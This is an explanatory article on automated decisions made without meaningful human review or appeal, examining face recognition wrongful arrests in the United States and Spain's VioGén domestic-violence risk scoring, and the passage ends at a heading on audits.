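# Automated decisions without human review or appeal in policing, warfare and insurance

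## What counts as an automated decision, a review and an appeal

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose benefit payments stop or whom the police arrest. Mistakes occur in all of these decisions, and some can be repaired more fully than others. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim can reopen it and pay. A police force that arrests the wrong man can release and compensate him, but he has still spent the night in a cell. A missile strike on the wrong house cannot be undone.

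In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, as did 10% of large ones, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The figures are low partly because the legal category covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, and many organisations class their systems as "decision support" instead. Whether that classification is correct depends on what the human does in practice.

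In the strict sense, an automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, with no human judgment that could change the outcome. Decision support is software that recommends, ranks or scores while a human formally decides. The software need not be artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, also includes programs that follow fixed rules. An adverse decision is one that harms or refuses the person it concerns.

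### Where the human stands

Institutions differ in when, if ever, they involve a person in an automated decision. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone looking at the case, as when a lender's website refuses a loan. Under case-by-case approval, or "human in the loop", the output takes effect only after a person accepts it. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under appeal-only review, the output takes effect by itself, and a person examines it later only if somebody affected complains.

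*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of these roles, separates approval from supervision by asking whether a decision ordinarily requires the human to act. The system waits when an approver is away, but continues when a supervisor is. According to the taxonomy, a supervisor with a real capacity to monitor the system may still give better oversight than an approver who accepts everything without scrutiny.

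Review and appeal can be combined. An insurer may have a clerk approve each denial and a panel hear appeals, so that a wrong denial can be caught at either stage. An appeal panel alone does not turn an automated decision into a human one, because most cases never reach it.

### When approval is empty

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers were formally in charge of every classification and had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they could do very little in practice. They had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

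Australia's Robodebt scheme failed for a different reason. From 2016 to 2019 it compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS says they had the power and understanding to reject them. But management set targets that rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

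Both are cases of rubber-stamping, which is formal human approval without an independent check. This can happen without laziness or bad faith. Conscientious people are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. Expertise does not reliably prevent it. The EDPS cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate. The job itself is also difficult. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, points out that engineers install an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working well.

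An outsider cannot tell a rubber stamp from a careful reviewer by a high rate of agreement alone. If the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 times. Under the ICO's 2019 guidance, as summarised by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), decisions may count as solely automated in law if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output.

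A more direct test is to plant errors. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends giving operators known anomalies, where this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and how fast they respond. A reviewer who approves 40 out of 50 planted errors is catching only a fifth of them.

### What a reviewer needs

Meaningful human review is review by someone who has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result, and who can do so without being penalized. Reviewers who fear a penalty are unlikely to use their authority.

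Time is the easiest of these to check. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and reviewers who have no other tasks while they review. The time needed depends on the question. A reviewer can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence.

A reviewer needs more information than the system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the reviewer the system's confidence, the factors behind the result and the system's known limits at the moment of decision. Even that may not be enough, because all of it comes from the system under review. California's privacy rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), require the reviewer to analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision. A reviewer who sees a risk score but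 no case file can do little more than confirm that the score exists.

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the program that produced the output. A doctor may know a great deal about back pain but nothing about how a program estimates the length of a hospital stay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes training that includes cases where the output is known to be wrong, which at least gives reviewers some practice in rejecting it.

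Experts who advise on an automated system may lack the authority to change it. When Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Around 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Reviewers should face no penalty for overriding a decision. Institutions break this condition without noticing more easily than the others, because the penalty is often a performance target. If a manager counts files closed per hour, every override lowers the reviewer's score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats a reviewer's willingness to intervene as part of the capacity to do so, and includes effort and damage to reputation among the factors that affect how feasible an intervention is. The EDPS, following work by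 Sterz and colleagues, also requires "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer must be trying to protect the people concerned. It gives Robodebt as an example in which all the other conditions were met but this one was not.

These conditions make correction possible but do not guarantee it, and experiments on reviewers give grounds for caution. The conditions also cannot make up for a bad system. If software needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the checklist recommends keeping it out of use until its operator has fixed it.

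### Appeals and audits

An appeal is a request by the affected person, after the decision, for someone with the power to reverse it to decide again. The person who hears it needs the same things as any other reviewer. The ICO, citing European guidance, adds that the reviewer should consider any further information the affected person supplies. The great advantage of an appeal over an internal check is that the affected person can supply facts the reviewer lacks. A man whom software has matched to a robbery, for example, can say where he was that evening.

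A decision is contestable if the affected person can learn of it, see its grounds, dispute them and obtain a correction. An appeal doesn't help someone who can't do all four. Some people never learn that software played a part in their case.

Others receive an explanation that doesn't help them contest the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time. Such advice assumes that the present decision was sound. If the lender recorded her income wrongly, she needs to see the figure it used. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) makes the same distinction between asking why a decision came out as it did and asking whether it was correct.

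Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence a person needs to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and they adopt the lower standard in their account of contestability. That seems right, because an institution that demands proof of error before it opens the file shuts out everyone whose proof is inside the file. The affected person already has to find the mistake, while the institution may prefer that nobody find it, since admitting an error can bring liability. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that it is doubtful whether decision-makers should automate a decision at all if they cannot give enough support for contesting it.

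Another argument for appeals does not depend on how many errors they catch. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses procedural justice research to argue that accuracy alone does not make people accept unwelcome decisions, but that they do accept them when they can question them and get an impartial second look, with a deadline and a remedy.

In an audit, a system's operator or an outsider systematically examines the system's outputs or process across many decisions. An audit can reveal patterns that no single appellant could see, but a good overall record does not show that a particular decision was right.

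Auditors count two kinds of error. A false positive flags someone wrongly, such as an honest claimant marked as a fraudster, and a false negative misses someone who should have been flagged. Which is worse depends on the task. In a system that estimates the danger from a violent partner, for example, a false negative can leave the victim without protection. Auditors who look only at flagged cases will never find a false negative, so the EDPS checklist includes sampling both positive and negative outcomes. It also includes an analysis of every override and an independent third-party audit.

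### How many errors remain

A simple formula shows how review and appeal work together:

Wrong decisions left standing = D × e × (1 − c) × (1 − a × s)

D is the number of adverse decisions, and e is the share of them that are wrong before any review. The reviewer catches a share c of the wrong decisions. Of the people still wrongly treated after review, a is the share who appeal, and s is the share of those appeals that succeed.

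In an invented example, a system produces 10,000 refusals, of which 10%, or 1,000, are wrong. The reviewer catches a fifth of these, leaving 800. One in a hundred of those 800 people appeals, and 80% of the eight appeals succeed, so about 794 wrong refusals remain. The table, whose figures are also invented, changes one number at a time.

| Change from the first case | D | e | c | a | s | Wrong decisions left |
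|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 794 |
| Half of the wrongly treated appeal | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 480 |
| The reviewer catches four errors in five | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 198 |
| The system errs half as often | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 397 |
| Nobody can appeal | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 800 |

An appeal process that almost nobody uses is little better than none, even if its hearings are fair. In the first case, 792 errors would still stand even if all eight appeals succeeded.

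The last row describes a person killed by a strike, for whom a is zero. Relatives may obtain an apology or a payment, but they cannot have the decision reversed, so the rate of uncorrected errors depends only on how often the system is wrong and how often the reviewer notices.

Some of these quantities are easier for an outsider to learn than others. Institutions usually know D, and appeal bodies often publish an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse. Measuring e and c is expensive because someone must independently establish the truth for a sample of cases. The overturn rate is a poor substitute for e because it covers only the decisions that people appeal. In the first case above, if only the eight wrongly refused people appeal, the overturn rate is 80%, while the share of surviving refusals that are wrong is about 8%. In practice, some rightly refused people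 also appeal, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so, so the published rate may be far above or below the error rate.

The formula also leaves out the harm people suffer before a correction. It counts a refusal reversed after nine months as no error, even if the patient went without treatment in the meantime. The EDPS points out that in policing, a system that picks out people for arrest and search can do harm before any human assessment leads to their release.

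### The case for automating

None of this shows that institutions should stop using software to make decisions. The ICO lists faster processing, more consistent application of rules and better fraud detection among the potential benefits, and British financial firms report higher productivity and lower costs. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, though this is the department's own forecast. Faster decisions can also help claimants, who get the money they are owed sooner.

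The more serious argument is that officials working without software also make mistakes. They get tired, hold prejudices and disagree with each other about identical files. The formula applies to them too, with their own e. Huang and Grote report the objection that critics hold algorithms to a double standard, demanding a transparency that they have never demanded of traditional institutions. The objection has some force, since a program's 10% error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people err on the same cases. Adding a human to a good program does not always improve it, either. The EDPS cites a warning by Crootof and colleagues that human slowness and bias can undo the speed and consistency that justified the software.

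Comparing error rates leaves out the number of refusals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software halves the error rate to 5% but makes refusals so easy that an institution issues five times as many. With the other values of the first case unchanged, 1,984 wrong refusals remain instead of 794. There will also be more correct refusals, and whether this is worthwhile depends on what a wrong refusal does to the person who receives it.

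A faulty rule in software gives the wrong result for everyone who meets its condition, so it can produce thousands of bad decisions before anyone notices. But an auditor can rerun the rule on old cases, and the operator can then correct all the bad decisions together. This is hardly possible when two hundred caseworkers have made separate judgments.

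## Arrests based on face recognition matches

Police use face recognition software to identify people in photographs, often stills from security cameras. In the United States, the software is formally decision support because it only suggests names. A detective decides whom to investigate, and a judge usually signs a warrant before an arrest. Even so, after false matches, police have jailed people who had never visited the state where the crime took place.

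### From photograph to warrant

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how a face recognition search works. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, filed it for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested in 2024. An operator uploads a photograph of the unknown person (the probe image). The software finds the face and converts its features into a string of numbers called a template. It compares this template with those of all the photographs in a database (the gallery), gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns a list of the closest faces. An investigator then picks a candidate, may show that person's photograph to a witness in a lineup, and applies for a warrant.

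The score measures how close two templates are. Some systems express it as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000. A "93 percent match" therefore does not mean a 93% chance that both photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the software searched and on whether the culprit is in the gallery. If he isn't, a system that returns the nearest faces will return only the faces of other people.

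Suppose a gallery holds photographs of 10 million people, and the software reports a false match once in every million comparisons. Each search compares one face with all 10 million photographs, so it produces about ten false matches. If the culprit is also in the gallery and the software finds him, the list has about eleven names, and a name picked from it at random has about a 9% chance of being the culprit's. If the culprit is in the gallery in half of all searches, 100 searches yield about 1,000 false matches and 50 true ones, so fewer than 5% of the names are the culprit's.

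Real galleries can be larger. The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, runs the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES) for agencies across the state. It held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU. At the same invented error rate, a search of a gallery that size would give nearly 40 false matches.

The top face on a candidate list is more likely to be the right person than the tenth. A detective can also rule out a man who was in prison on the day of the crime, but that information has to come from outside the software.

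### Accuracy in tests and on camera footage

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs from many developers. The best ones rarely make errors on clear photographs taken from the front. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2020 that one leading program in NIST's tests had an error rate of 0.1% with good mugshots and 9.3% with pictures of people who were not posing. Developers have improved their programs since, so these figures are more useful for comparing good and bad images than for estimating current error rates.

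Police often search with poor images. The submitted image may come from a camera near a ceiling, while the gallery photographs it is compared with are mostly mugshots and driving licence pictures, evenly lit and with the face towards the camera. According to federal forensic guidance quoted by the ACLU, current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and 64 is enough only in ideal conditions. Having a person check the result may not make up for a poor image. The ACLU's lawyers put the average error rate of professional facial examiners in simulated searches at about 30%, though they do not name the study.

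In 2019 NIST reported that many face recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others. When the programs compared pairs of photographs, false match rates were higher for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. When they searched a gallery, rates were higher for Black women. The differences varied widely between programs and were very small in some of the most accurate ones. Most of the Americans known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match are Black, according to Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers. That is consistent with NIST's results, but it could also reflect whom police search for and whose mugshots they hold.

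### The case for the tool

A match is poor evidence, but the same arithmetic makes it a useful lead. A detective who has a picture of a suspect's face but no name starts with millions of possible suspects, and the search in the example above reduces them to eleven. If she then checks where each of them was, a false match does little harm to an innocent person. Other leads are unreliable too, since informants sometimes lie and witnesses sometimes pick the wrong person.

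There is less evidence on how many crimes face recognition helps solve. The New York Police Department reported that its detectives requested 9,850 searches in 2019, which produced 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murder cases. These figures don't show how many of the possible matches helped solve a crime, or how many of the cases detectives would have solved anyway.

Police leaders generally agree that a match is only a lead. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, ran the search that led to Dillon's arrest. Its sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition match as probable cause, the reasonable grounds that the US Constitution requires for an arrest.

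### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The following account comes from his lawyers' amended complaint, and much of it is allegation.

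The next day an officer used his cellphone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The man's face in these photographs was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images to neighbouring agencies, and the lawyers believe that he sent these photographs instead of the footage itself. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a search and emailed him the result on 15 December. O'Connell recorded it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the lawyers, Walters did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or what their scores were.

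It is unclear which system Walters used. The ACLU of Florida's original complaint of 10 June 2026, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), named FACES. The amended version of July no longer identifies the system and drops the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, without explaining either change. *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025), in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that the Jacksonville office uses FACES, which runs algorithms from the company Idemia.

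O'Connell called Dillon the day he got the match. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon then called the police in both cities, and someone at each department told him that O'Connell's call sounded like a hoax or a scam.

In January an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked out Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl the photographs. The same week, an analyst searched licence-plate records for Dillon's two vehicles and found no record of either in the county around the date of the incident. Nobody touched the file for the next six months.

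On 31 July 2024 O'Connell requested a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's identification. He allegedly left out the plate search, Dillon's denial and scar, the quality of the photographs, the distance to Fort Myers, and the manager's statement that the suspect was a regular customer. The plate search proves little, since Dillon could have travelled in another car. The last two omissions matter much more, because a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular customer at that McDonald's.

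A judge signed the warrant the next day. On 26 August a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. He spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

The agencies blame one another or decline to comment. Jacksonville Beach police said that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. The Pinellas sheriff's office, then still a defendant, called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false". It added that face recognition results are never matches and that the officer who made the decision was solely liable, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told the station that it could not comment on pending litigation. According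 to the lawyers, the deputy who came to Dillon's door told him that the investigation was "all Jacksonville".

### Why the lineup did not confirm the match

O'Connell had two pieces of evidence, the software's match and the manager's identification, but the second depended on the first. The software had searched a huge number of faces for those most like the man in the footage. If its candidate was innocent, he was on the list because he looked like the culprit. Police normally fill the other places in a lineup with people who resemble the candidate, and they probably look less like the culprit than he does. Even a witness with an excellent memory could therefore confidently pick the wrong man.

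A witness's identification is much weaker evidence if an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit. As a hypothetical example, suppose a face recognition candidate has a one in eleven chance of being the culprit, and the witness would pick the culprit 80% of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, her choice raises the chance of guilt from 9% to 44%. If the innocent suspect would be a close lookalike whom she would pick 70% of the time, her choice raises it only to about 10%.

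Police can independently confirm a match only with evidence that does not depend on what the suspect looks like. Dillon's lawyers believe the culprit ordered through the restaurant's app, which would have linked him to a phone number, email address or payment card. They allege that the police never asked for those records. Police could also have used phone location data to test the match.

Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a lineup appeared to confirm a false match. In other wrongful arrests, an officer only compared the two photographs and thought they looked alike. This is no better, because the officer is judging the same resemblance that the software has already measured, and automation bias makes the officer more likely to agree with the match.

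### Other arrests and the known total

In a case similar to Dillon's, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match and a lineup, and held him for about thirty hours. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid, who lived there, in November 2022 on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a state he had never visited. In September 2023, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned. According to his lawsuit, Killinger showed the officer identification in his own name, but the officer did not believe it and took him to jail, where fingerprints established who he was.

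Some of the people police arrested were visibly different from the suspect. Yu and Wessler mention a woman who was eight months pregnant and a man who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

Reviewers sometimes reject a match. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota. She alleges that police in Fargo relied entirely on a match from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police. According to her lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, police in neighbouring West Fargo had the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If that is right, the two departments differed in how they reviewed the same match.

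The number of known wrongful arrests based on face recognition matches in the United States rose during 2026. Yu and Wessler counted 14. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (2026) put the total at 15 by 10 June. In late September, Attack of the Fanboy, citing a Fox News report, attributed a count of at least 16 to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police practice.

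The true number is almost certainly higher, because cases can take years to surface. Maryland police wanted Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, for bank fraud, and she spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021. Her case became public only in April 2026. People may never learn that software identified them, and the ACLU's Nathan Freed Wessler says that police sometimes deliberately avoid noting their use of AI. Neither of the ACLU's 2026 lists includes Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose wrongful arrest is the subject of a lawsuit in Kentucky.

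Sixteen is also small compared with the number of searches. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 a month, according to the ACLU of Florida. But most searches presumably do not end in an arrest, so this comparison is little help in estimating how often an arrest that follows a match is wrong.

### Why the courts let the arrests through

A judge can refuse a warrant application, but she may not have the information she needs to decide. She reads the officer's sworn account without hearing from the suspect, so if the officer leaves out facts that point away from the suspect, she cannot weigh them. The judge in Dillon's case read about a 93% match and a confident witness, but the application allegedly left out all the reasons to doubt either one.

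In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the security footage through a face recognition system. He then swore that he had found Osorio's mugshot with "investigative tools", according to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report from Diario Judicial. The judge may not have known that software was involved. Osorio spent about two weeks in jail in January 2025, and a grand jury, which reviews the prosecution's evidence before trial, indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

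Written policies did not prevent either arrest. Florence's rules state that a match cannot establish probable cause without further investigation. In Jacksonville Beach, officers must act on the department's "own identity determination" and not solely on the software's results. But the ACLU points out that the Jacksonville Beach rules set no standard for corroboration, so an officer could treat a lineup built around the match as the department's own determination.

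A trial should be a stronger test, because the defendant can answer the evidence, but only if he has seen it. In 2015 an analyst in Jacksonville used the FACES system to identify Willie Allen Lynch as the man in a poor photograph of a $50 drug sale. Lynch said the match was false. According to the ACLU, the court did not give him enough material to challenge the system, and detectives later conceded they had never received the photographs of the other possible matches. The jury might have seen someone in them who looked more like the seller.

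The main remedy for a wrongful arrest is a lawsuit afterwards. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Osorio's case against Kilmer to proceed. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not find him liable.

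Lawsuits can also change the rules. Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's case, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition match and a lineup. They also need independent evidence against a person before putting him in a lineup, and they agreed to an audit of earlier cases in which they used face recognition to obtain a warrant. The ACLU's lists contain no Detroit arrest after February 2023, which is encouraging but weak evidence because cases come to light slowly. Indiana law has a similar rule, and at least twenty jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology altogether.

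Detroit's rule would have blocked the application against Dillon, which rested on a match and a lineup. It addresses the central problem better than a general instruction to treat matches as leads, because it specifies what does not count as confirmation. The rule still depends on officers telling prosecutors and judges that they used the software.

Even a good settlement repairs only part of the harm to the people arrested. Fargo officials acknowledged errors in Lipps's case in March 2026, but she had lost her home and car by the time she left jail. Dillon waited almost a year for the authorities to expunge his arrest, and his mugshot came off a county website only after a television reporter intervened. His lawyers believe his photographs are still in the gallery, where any new search could match him again.

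## Spain's police risk score for domestic violence, and what audits can establish

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. The interior ministry introduced it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. In September 2026 it covered about 110,000 active cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*). Most of the harm from VioGén comes from false negatives rather than false positives such as wrongful arrests. Women with low ratings get little protection, and some of their partners attack them again.

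### From the interview to the score

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of technology, describes the version that police began using in 2019. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, and marks each one as present or absent. The software adds up the weights of those present and converts the total into one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

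The designers published the cut-offs for the previous version, 4.0. Totals could run from 0 to about 77. A total up to 9.353 meant negligible risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and above that extreme. The designers had followed 3,907 women who reported abuse in the autumn of 2015 until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60% of the cases and tested it on the other 40%. They gave extra weight to thirteen indicators linked to homicide, including death threats, harassment and the woman's own belief that the man might kill her.

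Since the lowest possible total was 0, an indicator could raise a woman's score but never reduce it. Anything she left out, or the officer failed to ask about, could only make her look safer than she was. Women leave things out because they are afraid, ashamed or exhausted. They often answer the questions straight after an assault. One woman Eticas interviewed had an anxiety attack during the questionnaire and went to hospital.

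The risk level determines what the police do next. A woman at extreme risk gets round-the-clock police protection and a new assessment within 72 hours. The police reassess high-risk cases within seven days, medium-risk cases within 30 and low-risk cases within 60. Women with higher scores may also get patrols near their homes, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements, while those with lower scores mainly get follow-up calls. In 2021, 87% of the 69,469 active cases were at the negligible or low level, and fewer than 1% were high or extreme.

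### What officers and judges can change

In the version Eticas examined, officers could raise the software's risk level but not lower it. This restriction is sensible because it protects a woman from an officer who doesn't believe her and still lets a careful officer raise a level that is too low. But officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2014 thesis that Eticas cites. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later.

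The officers' working conditions are a better reason for concern than the 95% figure, which alone does not prove that they rubber-stamped scores. Eticas reports that only 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitored VioGén cases specialised in gender violence. It also cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the score when the pandemic increased their workload.

A judge who decides on a restraining order gives the case a second review, but that review is not always independent of the police score. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, reported that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. According to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal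 record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk and protect her adequately.

Other judges give the score less weight. Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with negligible or low ratings (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*). Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said that nobody has systematically studied how the score influences police and courts.

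A woman can dispute her rating only if she knows it, and about a third of the 31 women Eticas interviewed had not been told theirs. One woman, whom the New York Times calls Luz, repeatedly got a low rating because she was afraid to tell everything to officers she knew personally. After a specialist lawyer helped her supply facts the software had never received, the police raised her level to extreme and guarded her around the clock. Few women have a lawyer when they first answer the questions.

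### Deaths after low ratings

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said that nobody interviewed them. Hemid obtained a restraining order a few days later, but family and friends said her husband moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because of the low score. Seven weeks after her report, her husband stabbed her to death.

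Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry declined to disclose their ratings, so the New York Times used reports by a Spanish judicial agency that listed the scores of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as negligible or low risk.

The ministry replied that such an analysis does not give an accurate picture. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner from the one the police had assessed. It also said that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. The 247 women were about 0.03% of the 814,000 who had reported abuse. The ministry called it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had helped to reduce violence against women, and according to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15%.

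That fall is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much VioGén contributed. Spain changed its laws and police practice over the same years, and if more women began to report milder abuse, that alone could have lowered the rate of repeat attacks. An experiment that randomly withheld protection from some women would settle the question, but it would be unethical for any police force to run one.

### Why the deaths do not give an error rate

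Of the 98 women killed, 55 had a negligible or low rating. That is 56% of the deaths, which doesn't mean VioGén gets 56% of cases wrong. In 2024, 83% of all active cases had a negligible or low rating, so if the ratings had nothing to do with danger, about 81 of the women killed should have come from that group. On these figures, a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated below that. The comparison is rough, because the deaths and the 83% come from different years. Protection may also have saved some of the higher-rated women, in which case the ratings separated dangerous cases from safer ones better than the deaths suggest.

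The score contains information about danger, but more than half of the known deaths occurred among the women who got the least protection. A low rating still implies some risk. If one in several thousand women with a low rating dies, the rating may have been reasonable given the answers on the form, even for the woman who died.

The ministry's figures on repeat violence are more useful because they cover everyone at a given risk level. About 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low reported further harm. The true figures are probably higher, since some women don't report a second attack. Even 14% is a high rate for a category called "low". Judging how well the software separates the levels would also require the rates for medium, high and extreme.

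Homicide is rare, which limits even a good score. In the designers' own study, a separate homicide scale added in 2019 flagged 84% of homicide cases and correctly left 60% of the other cases unflagged. Suppose police applied this scale alone to 100,000 women, of whom 30 will be killed (the ministry's figure of 0.03%). It would flag about 25 of the 30, along with about 40,000 women who will not be killed. Police cannot guard that many women around the clock, so they need a stricter cut-off, which will miss more of the 30.

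About three quarters of the women killed by partners since 2007 had no VioGén score, because nobody had reported the abuse to the police. Officers can now open a case without a complaint from the woman, and such cases make up 25% to 30% of new ones, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). Opening cases this way may prevent more deaths than improving the score's weights would.

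### VioGén 2

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out the rules for a new version, VioGén 2. VioGén 2 has no "negligible" risk level. Each of the four remaining levels brings compulsory protection and follow-up measures, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025). The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that police must also enter more information, agencies can share it more easily, and some women get personal protection plans.

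Abolishing the negligible level helps women if it brings them follow-up they would not otherwise have had. It doesn't make the software better at identifying the women in most danger, because a woman whose risk the old version would have wrongly rated negligible may now be wrongly rated low. A 33-year-old woman murdered in Alhaurín el Grande, in the province of Málaga, in January 2026 had been rated low risk, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén, que ampliará sus indicadores* (2026). Her case, like the earlier deaths, gives little indication of how often the new version is wrong.

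After a year, Belén Crego, the ministry official in charge, told El País that the change had been "very positive" technically and operationally because it let police manage cases faster. Faster case management does not show that the risk scores are accurate. The ministry also planned a major revision of the indicators, adding attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, digital abuse and threats to kill the children, and dropping indicators that no longer predict violence.

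An outside research centre with access to the data, Crímina at the Miguel Hernández University in Elche, is under contract to test how well the existing indicators predict violence and whether the system needs new ones (El Español, *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026). It had not announced results as of May 2026. Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that by December the ministry was still preparing a new protocol, which the next government would have to introduce.

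### An audit without the data

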